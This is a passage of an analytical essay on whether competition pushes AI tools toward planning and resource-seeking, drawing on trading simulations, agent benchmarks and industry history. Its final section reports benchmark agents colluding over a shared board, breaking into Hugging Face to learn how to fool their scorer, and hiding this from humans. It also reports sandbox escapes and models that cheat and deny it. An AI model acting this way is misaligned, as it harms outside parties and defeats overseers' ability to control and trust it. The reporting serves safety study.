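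$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,Q_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,\big(\text{profit} + 0.95\,\max Q_{\text{next}}\big)$$

The last term is the estimated value of the best order in the situation that followed. These programs were therefore designed to take later results into account, unlike the myopic learners in the earlier experiment. Each situation consisted of the asset's last price, its last value and its current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible orders, a program's whole policy was a table of 46,500 numbers.

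When there was little noise, two such programs typically earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which is about three-quarters of the gain a perfect cartel would make. This is consistent with the example, where a cartel earns 12.5% more than competitors do.

### How the programs learned to punish

The programs began by choosing orders at random, and large orders looked profitable. As they experimented less and relied more on their estimates, both traded heavily, and profits fell, as did the estimated value of large orders. Occasionally, a program tried a smaller order after a moderate price move, and this worked better. Once both programs placed smaller orders after such moves, the price kept moving only moderately, so they kept placing smaller orders.

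However, the programs had learned that heavy trading was still the best response to a large price move. This worked as a punishment, although neither program had any representation of the other or its actions. Dou and colleagues call this process pattern recognition and contrast it with human coordination, which requires people to understand that they will be punished if they stop coordinating.

To test this explanation, the researchers disturbed the price after the programs had finished learning. A disturbance worth 0.25% of the programs' usual orders had no effect on their trading. Disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly heavy trading in the next round, as expected if the price had crossed a threshold. Trading remained heavy, though less so, for another round. When the researchers withheld the previous price from the programs, the extra profits disappeared.

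The programs also earned more than competitors would when there was a lot of noise, but for a different reason. Suppose a program places a large buy order and, by chance, many other traders buy at the same time. The price rises too far and the program loses money. It lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it may never correct the estimate. After a lucky gain, it keeps placing large orders and its estimate gradually returns to normal. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, both programs end up too cautious.

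Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They told them apart by forcing one program to trade more heavily for a single round. With little noise, both programs traded heavily in the next round. With a lot of noise, that program went back to its usual orders and the other didn't react. Making the programs more patient increased their extra profits when noise was low but had little effect when it was high. At intermediate levels of noise, neither mechanism worked as well and profits were lower.

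A trading program that gives up profit today and earns more over time might be responding to a threat, or it might have overgeneralized from a few losses. It isn't planning in either case, so a market full of such programs would look more strategic than it was.

### Whether the restraint would survive competition

Real competition might not preserve this behaviour. In a noisy market, each program is making a mistake, and a better algorithm could exploit the others' caution. Dou and colleagues accept that more advanced algorithms could disrupt this restraint. But they think speculators would avoid adopting them, because rivals would respond with better algorithms of their own until nobody made much money. They think traders may therefore settle on similarly basic programs.

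The race for speed is a good reason to doubt that the threat of a costly contest would keep traders' algorithms similar. Firms kept buying faster equipment as their rivals did the same, even though restraint would have saved all of them a great deal of money. A shared supplier might keep the algorithms similar more reliably, since firms that buy from the same company could end up with much the same program without anyone deciding to hold back.

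The programs also took a very long time to settle down. The simulations ran for about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, which at one round a second would be nearly eight months to about 1,600 years of continuous trading. Firms can train programs in simulation first, but the programs then need to behave the same way against opponents they haven't trained with.

Regulators can't easily check whether any of this is happening. The US securities regulator has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so such methods are in use. But researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. He argues that experiments on algorithms are still a good guide to real markets, because the programs can't distinguish an experiment from a real market. That seems right for a program that consists of a table of 46,500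 numbers, but a language model might well recognise a simulation. The argument also doesn't show that the simulated market has the right number of competitors or changes as much as a real one.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the behaviour collusion. To collude is to make a secret agreement, usually a wrongful one, and Dou and colleagues say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for noisy markets, where the programs don't respond to one another's moves. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not call that case collusion. The word fits better where programs punish heavy trading, because economists have long used "tacit collusion" for restraint maintained by a threat without an agreement.

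The choice of word matters much more to a court than to the investors on the other side of the trades. In both cases, the simulated market became less liquid (trades moved prices more), and prices reflected the asset's value less accurately. The conjecture doesn't depend on the word either, because programs that gain money at others' expense without intending to are still seeking resources in the broad sense, as trees do when they shade their neighbours.

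### Traders that plan a bubble

The same three economists then gave their learning traders an explicit planning component. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators that anticipate how their trades will affect later conditions. Other traders in the market buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall. If the speculators buy together, these followers push the price up further, and the speculators can then sell to them at a profit.

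Creating a bubble together and then selling is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is well above the asset's value, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so the plan is hard to sustain. A speculator who refuses to help create the bubble is also hard to punish, because without a bubble that speculator has little profit for the others to take away. When the followers reacted strongly enough to price changes, the planning traders still learned to create bubbles and then sell in a coordinated way, without communicating.

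Goldstein presented this result and the earlier one at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum. In his comparison, the planning traders amplified a rise in the asset's value and then brought the price back down, unlike traders that only reacted to past outcomes. He expects this result to concern regulators more than the earlier one, because the planning traders' behavior makes prices unstable as well as less informative.

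It is also better evidence for step 2 than anything in the first study. The profitable behaviour takes several stages, and the early ones make sense mainly because of the later ones. The planning traders found it in a setting where reactive traders behaved differently. But the researchers installed the planning component, so the experiment doesn't show competition producing planners from simpler programs. To test whether planners would spread, researchers would need a market containing both kinds of trader, with money moving towards whichever kind earned more after computing costs.

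Finance is a poor test of step 3 because a trading program's task is to gather a resource, as the video recommenders' was. Evidence for step 3 would require a trader that used its profits or its influence over prices for something else, such as keeping itself in operation, and these simulations didn't allow that.

### Language models that trade

Language models can at least write out a plan before they trade. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents whose written reasoning showed an intention to buy were significantly more likely to place buy orders. Their reasoning also predicted their price forecasts. The study interprets the reasoning as a cause of the trades. The reasoning came first, but a correlation would also appear if the model had already chosen a trade and then wrote reasons to match.

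Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee good trading results, and historical tests can greatly overstate those results. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury discusses the paper *Profit Mirage*, which compared trading agents' performance before and after the end of their models' training data. On the earlier period, returns sometimes reached thousands of per cent. On later data, the best agents lost at least half of their performance and many made essentially nothing. The models had probably learned the earlier price movements during training, so they could appear to predict events they had memorized.

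A firm that tests fifty agents on past data and keeps the most profitable one may be selecting for memory of that data rather than foresight. The winner's written explanations might still be full of careful analysis.

Tests on live markets avoid this problem. To check whether agents were guessing, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) measured how the same trades performed when made later. The delayed trades consistently did worse, which suggests that the agents were responding to current information. They relied more on news in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more on price trends in stock markets. Using current information is a weaker achievement than earning more than a simple rule would.

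*When Agents Trade* (2025) compared language-model agents in live trading with a strategy of buying an asset and holding it. It found that an agent's framework, the surrounding program that gathers information and organises decisions, affected results more than the choice of language model did. If this holds generally, competition among trading agents may reward firms for designing better frameworks before it rewards them for using models that reason more deeply. Part of what looks like an agent's strategy would then come from its designers.

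Some trading agents apparently don't adapt to market conditions even when they could. *TraderBench* tested 12 models in simulated cryptocurrency markets with four increasing levels of price manipulation. Seven of them scored about 33 at every level, varying by less than one point. *TraderBench* concludes that these models were using fixed strategies. A language model that is capable of planning can still trade this way, so buying a more expensive system doesn't necessarily give an investor one that plans its trades.

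### What selection can detect in slower markets

Funds that hold investments for months have time to reason. Ten minutes of computing makes no difference to a trade that will take a year to pay off, so *c* is small compared with the money at stake. Human judgement should also last longer in these funds. Goldstein expects people to remain in markets because they may have sources of information that algorithms lack, even if algorithms are better at learning from prices.

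Selection has far fewer results to act on when traders make few bets. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, said that the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions. If all its bets were independent and of equal size, a trader with that record would have only slightly better than even odds of being ahead after 100 bets, and about a 93% chance after 10,000. Trading in the shares of the hundred largest London companies produced over 50,000 races a day, so a firm could find out very quickly whether a new program was better. A fund that made 100 separate bets a year would need a century to make 10,000.

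Clients rarely wait that long, and they may leave a fund because its plan has not paid off yet. Tiger Management, a large American hedge fund, avoided the technology shares that soared in the late 1990s. Its clients withdrew billions of dollars, and in March 2000, the month the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked, it announced that it was closing. The fund was largely right about those shares, but its clients judged it over a shorter period than the investment needed.

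Competition has rewarded speed most clearly where opportunities last for millionths of a second. There, planning has moved to the people who design the trading programs. Over seconds or minutes, reasoning can be profitable if fixed code handles the steps that can't wait for it. Over months and years, strategic depth may be worth far more, but a good planner can go out of business before anyone can tell its results from luck.

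## The industry's move from chat assistants to agents, 2023 to 2026

The first popular agents built on language models performed badly, and companies that judged them only by their early results would probably have abandoned them in 2023, but the leading AI companies kept developing them. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to its stock market listing documents. Tools and agents competed for the same customers during those three years, so the industry's experience tests the conjecture more directly than guppies or trading programs do, though the test is messier because the companies wanted agents to succeed.

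### From plugins to teams of agents

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it only answered questions. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look up flights or order groceries through other companies' services. A week later, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, in a loop. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 wrote a plan and a command. The program carried out the command and sent the result back to GPT-4, which then wrote the next command.

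Over 100,000 people bookmarked AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month. But it often got stuck repeating the same steps, and few people found a lasting use for it. OpenAI closed plugins in spring 2024. Later agents did better:

| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin (Cognition) | Work on programming jobs with its own editor and browser |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse |
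| December 2024 | Deep Research (Google) | Search the web repeatedly and write a report |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Fill in forms and place orders on websites |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Edit and test a programmer's files |
| May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | Do several programming jobs at once in the background |
| February 2026 | Agent teams in Claude Code | Split a job among several copies of the model |

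*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied Google's Deep Research. Selection requires traits to be inherited, and this copying passed a feature from one company's product to its rivals', though the companies did not intend to help one another.

### Why the agents of 2023 failed

GPT-4 was too unreliable for long chains of actions. If an agent makes a serious mistake on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes, its chance of getting through *n* steps is

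$$\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^{n}$$

An agent that makes a mistake on 5% of its steps and repairs none of them completes a 50-step job about 8% of the time. If it repairs four mistakes out of five, its chance rises to 61%.

Failed attempts also cost money. OpenAI charged 3 cents for every thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-4 read, and the standard version could handle about 8,000 at a time. A step that used all 8,000 cost 24 cents, so an attempt with 50 such steps cost about $12. At a success rate of 8%, the user would have paid an average of about $150 for each finished job.

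The main change was that models got better at correcting their mistakes. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and backtrack when an approach fails. OpenAI trained the first of these, o1, with reinforcement learning and released it in September 2024. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning too. Coding agents could also run a program, read the error message and try again.

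This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from planning. An agent that tries something, gets an error and tries something else resembles the Avida programs that relied on error recovery and did well without predicting anything. Coding agents do write plans and often follow them, but part of their success probably comes from easy trial and error.

### How long a job agents can finish

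METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon has grown very quickly:

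| Models | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and others, late 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

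The trend seems solid, although individual horizons are much less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It also found that a plausible error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier to achieve than the later tenfold increases.

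Succeeding half the time isn't enough for most businesses. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the best public models of early 2026 an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, compared with 12 hours at 50%. These figures imply that *β* is 2/3, so on the same curve a model would be at least 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds or less. Extending the curve that far is speculative, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks. But the estimate suggests why a company might still want someone to check the work of an agent that can sometimes do a week's work.

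The horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks rather than an agent's independence. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues plausibly that longer tasks require more initiative, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Agents often write in one go what a person would write in many small steps, so they can finish quickly a task that would take a person a long time.

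Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The Rundown AI reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate that 80% horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap may come from staff giving agents jobs that nobody could have done, but probably not all of it.

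Agents are weakest where nobody can check the result quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another trial, in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Foresight should matter most in work like this, because an agent can't keep trying things until a test passes. But companies have also trained models much less on such work, so the weakness doesn't prove that agents lack foresight.

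### What customers paid for

Anthropic's sales are the best available measure of demand for agents, because few ordinary consumers use its products. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% will use ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

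An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of this growth. Claude Code's run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's total run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February. Claude Code therefore brought in about 18% of revenue in February and at most about 30% of the growth since December. Agents' share is larger because other companies also build agents on Claude and pay Anthropic for each use, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much larger.

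The code editor Cursor offers a cleaner comparison because it sells a tool and an agent together. The tool suggests the next few words or lines of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. The agent takes a whole request and edits the files itself. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, reported in February 2026 that the agent had twice as many users as the tool. In March 2025, the tool had two and a half times as many users as the agent. The ratio of agent users to tool users grew fivefold in those eleven months, or about 16% a month. In the earlier invented example, planners gained on habit-followers by only 3% a round.

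Better models can explain a shift from chat to agents within one product, and so can the company's decision to make the agent more prominent on the screen. Brand and marketing can't easily explain it. Many programmers also use both chat and agents.

### Four ways of selecting agents

Customers were only one of the things that favoured agents. Developers also chose which versions of their models to keep, benchmarks ranked the models they released, and training by reinforcement learning strengthened some of a model's behaviour and weakened the rest. These differ in what competes, in how success is measured and in how long each variant has to prove itself:

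| What selects | Variants | Measure of success | Selection horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending | Rival products | Whether people keep paying | A day to a year |
| Developers' choice | Versions of a model or product | Internal tests and use by staff | Days to months |
| Benchmarks | Released models with their surrounding software | Share of tasks finished | One task |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts by one model | Whether the result passes a check | One attempt |

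Customers can switch quickly, so a company can lose sales within weeks if its model annoys them. According to inter.capital, Anthropic earns most from developers and businesses that pay by the token with no minimum commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers disliking several of its models while being impressed by a rival's.

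Per-token pricing also gives the seller a reason to prefer agents. If a chat reply uses 500 tokens and an agent's afternoon of work uses 5 million, the agent brings in as much revenue as 10,000 replies. YouTube had a similar reason to prefer longer viewing. A fixed monthly subscription has the opposite effect, since every extra token costs the seller money.

The developers who choose among versions of these tools are also heavy users of them. Claude Code began in 2024 as an experiment by one Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny, and Anthropic released it after it caught on with his colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. Programmers who test a model on their own work will tend to keep the version that gets more of that work done, which may be why agents got good at programming long before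 they got good at booking holidays.

Benchmarks put models that remained tools at a disadvantage. SWE-bench, which a team at Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced in October 2023, gives a model a real fault report from a software project and runs the project's tests on the repaired code. A model that explains the fault correctly but leaves the repair to the user scores zero. At first, the best model fixed about 2% of the faults, and by late 2025 the best fixed about 80% of a checked subset. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that most benchmarks for agents cover a single field, such as coding or law, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on other work.

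A benchmark stops selecting among AI tools once every serious competitor passes it, which is partly why METR has to keep finding longer tasks. A benchmark can also reward passing the check instead of doing the job, as Ofria's test did in Avida. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on METR's tasks of over eight hours.

Reinforcement learning probably did the most to make agents work, and it changed the selection horizon most clearly. Early chat assistants learned largely from people's ratings of single replies, so training didn't penalise a reply for trouble it caused ten messages later. When developers train a model on whole programming jobs, the final result affects the credit each action receives, so an early decision to read the documentation can be rewarded two hundred actions later. Each time developers train on longer jobs,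 they lengthen the horizon over which the model's behaviour has to succeed, which is step 1 of the conjecture.

Training is also slower on longer jobs. A model can attempt a short arithmetic problem thousands of times in the time one five-hour job takes, and a single pass or fail doesn't show which of the model's actions mattered. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of companies' computing power. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

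### Whether this was selection or design

The companies announced their plans to build agents in advance. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google devoted much of their 2025 conferences to agents. The Information reports that OpenAI concentrated on coding partly because it could help automate the company's own research. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached the first goal, which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks under human direction.

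Deliberate design can still be part of selection, but the conjecture is about AI tools that become planners without anyone intending it. Many people in this industry set out to build planners, and at the start the companies' own plans mattered most.

The failures of 2023 suggest that the move to agents required foresight. At the end of that year, chat assistants were the successful variant, with over 100 million weekly users, while AutoGPT was a curiosity and plugins would be discontinued within months. A process that only copied whatever was doing best would have produced more chat assistants. The companies instead spent heavily on agents because they predicted that better models would make agents useful. They accepted a loss for a later gain, as YouTube did when it demoted "trashy" videos, which would have been much harder for a process without foresight.

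Selection had more influence on which agents survived. Companies foresaw that agents would be valuable, but they were much worse at predicting which ones. They promised assistants that would shop and book travel. OpenAI built Operator for such errands, but within eight months it closed Operator as a separate product and moved its abilities into ChatGPT. Coding agents, one of which began as a side project, became the big earners.

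Competition may also have pushed companies to build agents before they lost any customers, because they expected to lose to rivals that had them. Such a decision looks free from the outside, even though the company may feel it has no choice. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing this way. He reports that the company's central plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He adds that it is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. Companies have to warn investors about risks when they sell shares, so some of this may be lawyers' caution, but the spending is consistent with what the company says.

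### What a company would have lost by refusing

If Anthropic had refused to sell agents, it would have given up at least the 18% of its revenue that came from Claude Code in February 2026, and probably much more by the autumn. It could also have lost the help its own engineers get from agents, which might matter more because it compounds. If two companies start level and agents let one of them improve its models 20% faster, the slower company will be more than seven months behind after three years. The slower company could avoid this by using agents internally and selling only tools, but it would still be building agents.

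No leading AI company has refused to build agents, so the commercial cost of refusing is unknown. The nearest case is LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop his Scientist AI. It started with about $30 million from donors, about what Anthropic took in every eight hours in the first half of 2026. LawZero has survived because it doesn't depend on customers, so its survival isn't evidence of how a tools-only company would do in the market.

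Delaying an agent doesn't always hurt the company that makes it. In March 2025 Apple postponed a version of its assistant Siri that would carry out tasks across a user's apps, because it wasn't reliable enough, and still reported record iPhone sales for the last quarter of the year. But people buy phones for many reasons, and a company that sells little except AI would have less protection from the effects of a delay.

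### Work that stayed with tools

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and many of them still use ChatGPT mainly as a tool. When OpenAI's researchers and outside economists classified a large sample of messages from personal accounts in 2025, about half were requests for information or advice, and only about 4% concerned programming. The distinction between a tool and an agent has since become less clear. ChatGPT may now run several searches of its own before it answers a question about train times, so it acts briefly as an agent, though the user still decides which train to catch.

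The cost of agents keeps companies from replacing many simpler tools with them. An email company that filters a billion messages a day would spend $10 million a day on an agent that cost one cent per message, and a small fixed program already does the job well. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of the strongest models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. OpenAI's median researcher used eight times that much computing in a day.

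Prices are falling, as the title of Rijo's article suggests, so some of this protection is temporary. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, think cheap agents may become good enough for many tasks even if the best ones stay expensive. They also point out that an agent needs access to other companies' systems, so those companies can shut it out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

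Liability and trust are slower to change. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot only gave information, and an airline that let an agent issue refunds would take on a larger risk. Shahidi and colleagues expect customers to want to know when an agent is likely to fail and who is to blame when it does.

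Companies that use agents often limit how much they do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey of 306 practitioners from late 2025, found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. OpenAI has strong reasons to delegate as much as it can, and its researchers gave agents longer and harder tasks during 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that they rarely delegated high-level planning. Drexler expected roughly this division of decisions.

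Many agent projects also fail. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of them by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, while the rest had relabelled chatbots and older software. When customers pay more for products called agents, competition rewards companies for using the label as well as for building real agents.

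Competition among users can even eliminate the benefits of agents. Shahidi and colleagues give job applications as an example. Software that makes applying almost effortless helps the first people who use it, but once everyone has it, employers receive several times as many applications and nobody's chances are better. An applicant who stopped using it would still fall behind, so people could keep using agents after most of the advantage had gone.

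Search engines, translation programs and compilers have mostly remained in use alongside agents. DeepL, a translation company, launched a general-purpose agent in 2025 and continued to sell translation. A coding agent may call a compiler hundreds of times in an afternoon, and Deep Research runs more searches for one report than most people would. Agents have therefore increased demand for some tools while replacing the people who used to operate those tools.

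## Whether today's agents seek access and resources beyond their task

Step 3 of the conjecture is that planners seek resources beyond what their task needs. The agents that companies now sell are a better test of this than trading programs and video recommenders, which can't test it because gathering money or attention is their task. These agents plan, work for hours on networked computers, and sometimes come across passwords and machines that nobody meant them to use.

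### When the instrumental argument makes a prediction

An agent that plans well has a reason to want money, computing power and access, whatever its goal is. Tarsney formalises this idea in a set of theorems. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but that its goals are unknown. If one option leaves open every outcome that another does, plus some others, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra power would help with any goal, as a large sum of money roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

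Such an agent will also take risks for power. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finishing a job, extra access would raise this to 60%, and it fails the job if someone catches it looking for access. If the chance of that is *p*, looking is worthwhile when

$$0.6\,(1-p) > 0.5$$

which means when *p* is below one in six. If the job is impossible by permitted means, the 0.5 becomes zero, and the agent gains by looking unless failure is certain.

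Real options are often harder to compare. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent only wants to avoid one outcome, it should rule that outcome out, because making another more likely would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of the one it wants to avoid. If it only wants to reach one outcome, it should make that outcome more likely, which gives a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goal.

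Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict more about agents that could gain near-absolute power than about agents with many strong rivals. For agents with such rivals, seeking power is risky and prevents them from getting other things they want. He also leaves open whether developers will give agents goals that make them averse to seeking power.

An agent with a set task is an easier case because its goal is roughly known. If the task is a test, information about how it is marked is one of the most useful things the agent can get.

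### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Two investigators from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

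ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave one another messages in a shared system. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents were using it. In under a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attackers gained access to private records and shared them on the board.

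The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything. They held it back because they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and an agent could have got full marks by handing in the text.

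METR used an AI model to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Most had several:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
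| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough because the investigators had no time to check them in detail. For about 60 of the agents, the scorer seemed to be the main reason.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but one went ahead anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents did not apply their scruples consistently. When one asked whether it should email a researcher to request data, another vetoed this as manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. At most six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

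### A means, a drive or a habit

Much of this looks like agents choosing a means to complete an assigned task. One agent considered an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in under 5% of cases and might ruin the agent's own submission in 20%. That agent was planning, and the agents' reasons for wanting access were instrumental. The impossible tasks also fit the case where an agent has almost nothing to lose by taking risks.

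Agents with a lasting drive for resources should also hold on to what they had gained, protect themselves and keep seeking access when it no longer helped with the task. There are few signs of this. Several agents risked or gave up their own chances so that others could learn how the scorer worked. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of those still running waited or told the others that a key had stopped working. A leading organiser seemed to lose interest once the search turned up no link to its own task, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

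The evidence doesn't rule out a drive, though. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought wider access, and agents later broke into parts of OpenAI's systems, during a period that METR didn't examine. Some also kept working for the group after this no longer helped their own task, and a goal that one agent passes to the next lasts longer than anything the Sokoban network had.

Habit would explain why many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests how training could produce such a habit. Working out what the grader wants brings a high reward under almost any scoring rule, much as money helps with almost any goal, so reinforcement learning should strengthen this tendency. The paper cites earlier work in which reasoning about the grader became more common as OpenAI trained its o3 model.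 An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board.

The most plausible explanation is that training gave the agents a strong habit of pursuing the score, and that by planning they found ways to do so, including using other people's computers. This is partly a guess, because the investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour.

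The incident supports a weaker version of step 3. The agents took far more than their task allowed, and more than it needed given how OpenAI scored them, but most apparently believed that what they were looking for would help with the task. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they believed this.

### How often agents overreach

One case can't show how common such behaviour is. The most relevant measurements come from Anthropic, which puts its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and counts the scenarios in which a model uses login details or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

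Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is more restrained even though it is also better at finding security flaws. So a more capable agent needn't seek more access or resources beyond its task.

Other tests measure cheating, a wider category. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tasks it had given to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or went beyond the task, for example by searching for a published answer or attacking the wrong system. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

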